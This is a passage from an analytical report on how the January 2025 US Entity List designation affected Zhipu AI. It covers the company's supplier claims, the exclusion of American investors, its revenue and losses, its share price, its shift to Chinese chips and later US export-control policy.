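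### What Zhipu told investors

The directors' argument rested on one factual claim, that Zhipu "did not rely on any EAR item" between 2022 and June 2025. If Zhipu had not needed items subject to the EAR, losing access to them would do it little harm. The directors' forecast also assumed that the United States would not widen the restrictions or list more companies. They included the designation among the risks of investing, which is consistent with the forecast because an amendment could make the restrictions harmful later.

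The claim seems at first to conflict with Zhipu's own research. In a 2022 paper, researchers from Tsinghua and Zhipu reported training GLM-130B on 96 Nvidia servers, each with eight A100 processors. The training took place between May and July 2022, within the period the directors were describing.

Rented computing could reconcile the two, because renting out computing power did not count as an export. Zhipu could have trained models on rented Nvidia chips without receiving an item subject to the EAR. Zhipu told investors that providers of computing resources were among its main suppliers. It also bought some hardware, but an A100 shipped to China from Taiwan before the October 2022 chip controls might not have been subject to the EAR.

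A company that uses American hardware can also say it does not "rely" on it, on the grounds that it could have used something else. Zhipu said it expected no major technical problems if it had to change computing providers. Its claim about reliance may well be true, but it shows only that Zhipu did not depend on items the EAR covered at the time, not that it could do without American technology.

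### American investors

The listing also changed who could invest in Zhipu. The US Treasury's outbound investment rule, which took effect on January 2, 2025, requires Americans to notify the Treasury of certain investments in Chinese companies whose AI systems take more than 10²³ computing operations to train. It bans such investments above a higher computing threshold.

GLM-130B probably passed the first threshold. Training is commonly estimated to take six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. GLM-130B has 130 billion parameters and its developers trained it on about 400 billion tokens, which gives roughly 3 × 10²³ operations.

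The rule also bans these investments if the Chinese company is on the Entity List, even when its models fall below the higher threshold. The January 2025 listing therefore banned US investments in Zhipu that had previously required only notice to the Treasury.

The Treasury rule shut Americans out of the share offering. In a notice of December 19, 2025, Knowledge Atlas Technology, as Zhipu was then called on the Hong Kong exchange, barred sales of the shares to "United States persons" as the rule defines them. The notice also excluded Americans under ordinary securities law, because the company had not registered the shares in the United States. Many foreign companies skip registration and still sell privately to large American institutions, but the Treasury rule prevented Zhipu from doing so.

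Americans could buy the shares once trading began, because the rule exempts publicly traded securities as long as the buyer gets no more than a minority shareholder's usual rights. The money goes to the shares' previous owner, not to Zhipu, but such purchases can still help Zhipu by supporting the price at which it later sells new shares.

The ban did not stop Zhipu from finding enough investors elsewhere, though American bidders might have pushed the price higher. According to Caixin Global (2025), 11 "cornerstone" investors, including the Chinese insurer Taikang Life, committed to buying before the offering opened and took nearly 70% of the shares. Zhipu raised more than HK$4.3 billion (about $560 million) at HK$116.20 a share, which valued the company at about HK$51 billion, according to Baker McKenzie (2026), the law firm that advised the underwriters.

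### Revenue, losses and the share price

Zhipu's revenue more than doubled in 2025, as it had in each of the two years before the listing. The 2025 figures come from Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, and the earlier ones from the offering documents.

| Year | Revenue (RMB million) | Growth | Loss (RMB million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 57.4 | – | 143.7 |
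| 2023 | 124.5 | 117% | 788.0 |
| 2024 | 312.4 | 151% | 2,958.0 |
| 2025 | 724.3 | 132% | 4,718.2 |

Zhipu's revenue grew more slowly in 2025 than in 2024 but faster than in 2023, so the annual figures show no obvious break at the listing. Growth was especially strong in the first half of 2025, almost all of which came after the listing, with revenue rising to RMB 190.9 million from RMB 44.9 million a year earlier.

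Zhipu's losses are very large for a company of its size. It spent RMB 3,180 million on research and development in 2025, more than four times its revenue. But it was already making similar losses before January 2025, and its loss fell relative to revenue, from about nine times in 2024 to six and a half times in 2025. The losses therefore give little reason to think that the listing hurt Zhipu, though they are a good reason to doubt its business model.

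Zhipu's early sales after the listing showed no sign of the damage to international cooperation that MLex had predicted. Zhipu began earning money from installing its models on overseas customers' own machines in 2024, when that work brought in less than RMB 1.5 million. In the first half of 2025 it brought in RMB 18.8 million, nearly a tenth of total revenue. Most of this came from Malaysia and Singapore, and the small remainder included sales in the United States, which the Entity List does not forbid. Sales are only a partial test of the prediction, because a university or chip company could have quietly dropped a joint project without affecting revenue.

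The share price rose much faster than the business. Zhipu's market value passed HK$1 trillion on June 22, 2026, after the company released its GLM-5.2 model. That was about 20 times its value at the January offering. Feng (2026) reported in *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* that the model ranked second on the Code Arena list for front-end web development, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

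Zhipu used the rally to raise far more money than it had in January. In July it sold new shares to selected investors at HK$1,588 each, nearly 14 times the January price. The sale was worth HK$31.4 billion, or about US$4 billion, according to *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements* (Cao, 2026).

The company also plans to sell shares on Shanghai's STAR Market, a technology exchange for mainland investors. Wu and Singh reported in *China's Zhipu AI plans to apply for Shanghai's Sci-Tech Board listing* that the new shares would make up 2% to 8% of the company. Zhipu hopes to raise up to RMB 15 billion. When it announced the plan in June, it also proposed changing its English name from Knowledge Atlas Technology to Z.AI Co., Ltd., and its Hong Kong shares have traded as "Z.AI" since July 17, according to HKEX's *Change of Company English Name* (2026).

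Zhipu's January 2025 prediction has therefore held up well on sales and fundraising. The share price is weaker evidence, because the HK$1 trillion valuation was more than 1,000 times Zhipu's 2025 revenue and mostly reflected investors' hopes about the future.

### Chinese chips and a computing shortage

Zhipu bought far less equipment after the listing. Its capital expenditure fell from RMB 462.3 million in 2024 to RMB 74.7 million in 2025, while its spending on computing services rose. The listing may have made hardware harder to buy, or Zhipu may have preferred to rent computing power, as many fast-growing software companies do. The accounts are consistent with either explanation.

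The company has also moved towards Chinese chips. In January 2026 it released GLM-Image, an image generator that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei hardware. If so, Zhipu can train a working model without Nvidia chips, although training an image generator of that size is a much smaller job than training a flagship language model.

Knowledge Atlas Technology described extensive work to make GLM-5, its main language model of early 2026, run well on Chinese chips. Its engineers rewrote low-level software so the chips would spend less time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The company said its models now ran about as efficiently on Chinese chips as on the best foreign ones.

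That claim concerns inference, or running a finished model to answer users' requests, so it does not show which chips Zhipu used to train GLM-5. Training is usually harder to move to new hardware, because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks and a fault in a few can interrupt the whole run. Good inference on Chinese chips would still help Zhipu a great deal, because any Nvidia chips it can rent would then be free for training.

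Zhipu told shareholders in the results announcement that it had been short of computing power since February 2026. It blamed the sudden popularity of OpenClaw, an AI agent whose long tasks use large amounts of computing. Zhipu raised the price of its coding subscription by 30% in February. By March, it was charging 83% more for API access than at the end of 2025, and it said demand still exceeded supply.

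Zhipu is growing more slowly than it could because it turns customers away for lack of chips, but the Entity List is not the only possible cause of the shortage. The China-wide controls already kept the best Nvidia chips from both Zhipu and rivals that are not on the Entity List, and demand for computing was high everywhere in 2026.

Zhipu's shares jumped 37% in July 2026 amid reports that it had completed a one-gigawatt computing centre using only Chinese chips (Chang, 2026, *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre*). A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Data centres on that scale usually cost tens of billions of dollars, far more than Zhipu has ever raised, so if the reports are right, partners probably paid for much of it. A working centre of that size would greatly ease the shortage and make Zhipu much less vulnerable to American export rules.

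### Did the listing fail?

Western journalists have attributed Zhipu's rise to factors largely unrelated to the Entity List. In *Zhipu share sale*, Dina (2026) linked the company's chance to raise money to a 2,000% rise in its shares and to the gap Anthropic left when it withdrew Fable 5. Nobody at BIS could have foreseen that withdrawal in January 2025.

eWeek's *Zhipu Leads China’s ‘AI Tigers’ With Hong Kong IPO* took a less favourable view of Zhipu's position, reporting that the designation had limited its access to some US technologies and suppliers. As a description of the law this is correct. It is not evidence of commercial damage, because eWeek did not name a product that Zhipu had wanted and failed to get. Zhipu's claim that it did not rely on such products could be true at the same time.

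BIS's stated concern was China's military. It never said it wanted to stop Zhipu from growing, though if it did want that, the listing has failed. Subscription sales to programmers don't show whether Zhipu has helped the armed forces more or less since January 2025.

The listing may have sped up Zhipu's move towards Huawei, but Zhipu would probably have gone in this direction anyway. A critic could argue that the listing backfired by prompting the move, since the timing fits and Zhipu's managers had an obvious reason to want suppliers that Washington could not cut off. But every large Chinese developer had much the same reason after the chip controls of 2022 and 2023, and DeepSeek, which is not on the Entity List, has also adapted its models to Huawei's chips.

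The listing itself probably slowed Zhipu's growth only slightly, if at all, at least until mid-2026. It added little to the general chip controls, and Zhipu raised billions of dollars without American investors. Defenders of the listing can reply that Zhipu would have grown even faster without it, which is plausible given the computing shortage and the exclusion of American investors.

It is also possible that officials never meant to stop Zhipu's growth and only wanted to keep American companies from contributing to it. The listing's design supports this, since BIS left out footnote 4 and Americans remained free to buy from Zhipu and use its models. However, such a modest aim makes the listing easy to call a success, because it requires only that American suppliers comply, whatever happens to Zhipu or the Chinese military.

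Zhipu's growth alone is not enough to choose between these explanations, because nobody can observe how the company would have done if BIS had not listed it. The best available substitute is a similar company that BIS did not list, such as MiniMax, a Shanghai developer that sold shares in Hong Kong in the same week as Zhipu. But MiniMax earns much of its money from consumer apps, while Zhipu mostly sells to businesses and programmers, so a difference in their growth could have many causes. A better test would compare many listed and unlisted AI companies before and after the listings, and include what they paid for computing. This would measure only commercial harm. To judge the effect on China's military, researchers would also need to know what it was getting from these companies before the listings.

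### US policy after January 2025

The Trump administration at first continued to add Chinese AI organisations to the Entity List. In March 2025 BIS added more than 50 Chinese entities, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and subsidiaries of the server maker Inspur. US policy then became tied to trade negotiations, and several of the resulting changes affect Zhipu.

The most important policy changes concern chip sales. In April 2025 the government required a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 anywhere in China, which briefly removed any advantage that unlisted companies had over Zhipu in buying it. The government reversed course that summer. In January 2026 BIS went further and began case-by-case reviews of applications to sell China chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, which is far more powerful than the H20.

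This could make Zhipu's listing matter more than it did at the start. An unlisted company such as Alibaba may now get a licence to buy H200s, but an application to supply Zhipu still faces a presumption of denial. Each time the US relaxes its general controls, Zhipu's rivals become eligible for chips that Zhipu cannot easily get. This puts Zhipu at a disadvantage only if its rivals receive the chips, and Chinese officials have at times discouraged companies from buying them.

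Washington has moved in the opposite direction on rented computing, towards tighter controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill meant to give BIS clear power over cloud use of controlled chips. The BIS rule of November 2026 on data centres that serve Chinese companies is the kind of wider restriction that Zhipu's directors had excluded from their forecast. Because the rule applies to Chinese companies generally, any harm to Zhipu would not be an effect of the listing. The rule could, however, weaken the old defence that renting a chip is different from receiving one.

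A BIS rule of September 29, 2025 also automatically extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties. BIS suspended the rule for a year from November 10, 2025, as part of a trade truce with China, so it was due to return in November 2026 unless BIS renewed the suspension. Nine Zhipu subsidiaries are already listed by name, but the rule would also restrict its others, including any that it sets up abroad to sell its models or rent computing power.

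The truce seems to have affected new listings as well. Press reports in June 2026 said that Washington had held off listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies, even though the End-User Review Committee had already approved the listings. If those reports are right, DeepSeek's absence from the list does not mean that officials considered it less of a risk than Zhipu. Part of the reason Zhipu was listed and DeepSeek was not may be that the committee decided on Zhipu before the truce.

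Zhipu still appears to be on the list as of December 2026, with no known notice of removal. A trade deal could change that, since diplomacy helped get the three Indian organisations removed in January 2025. But removing Zhipu would be harder than delaying a new listing, because every agency on the committee would normally have to agree.
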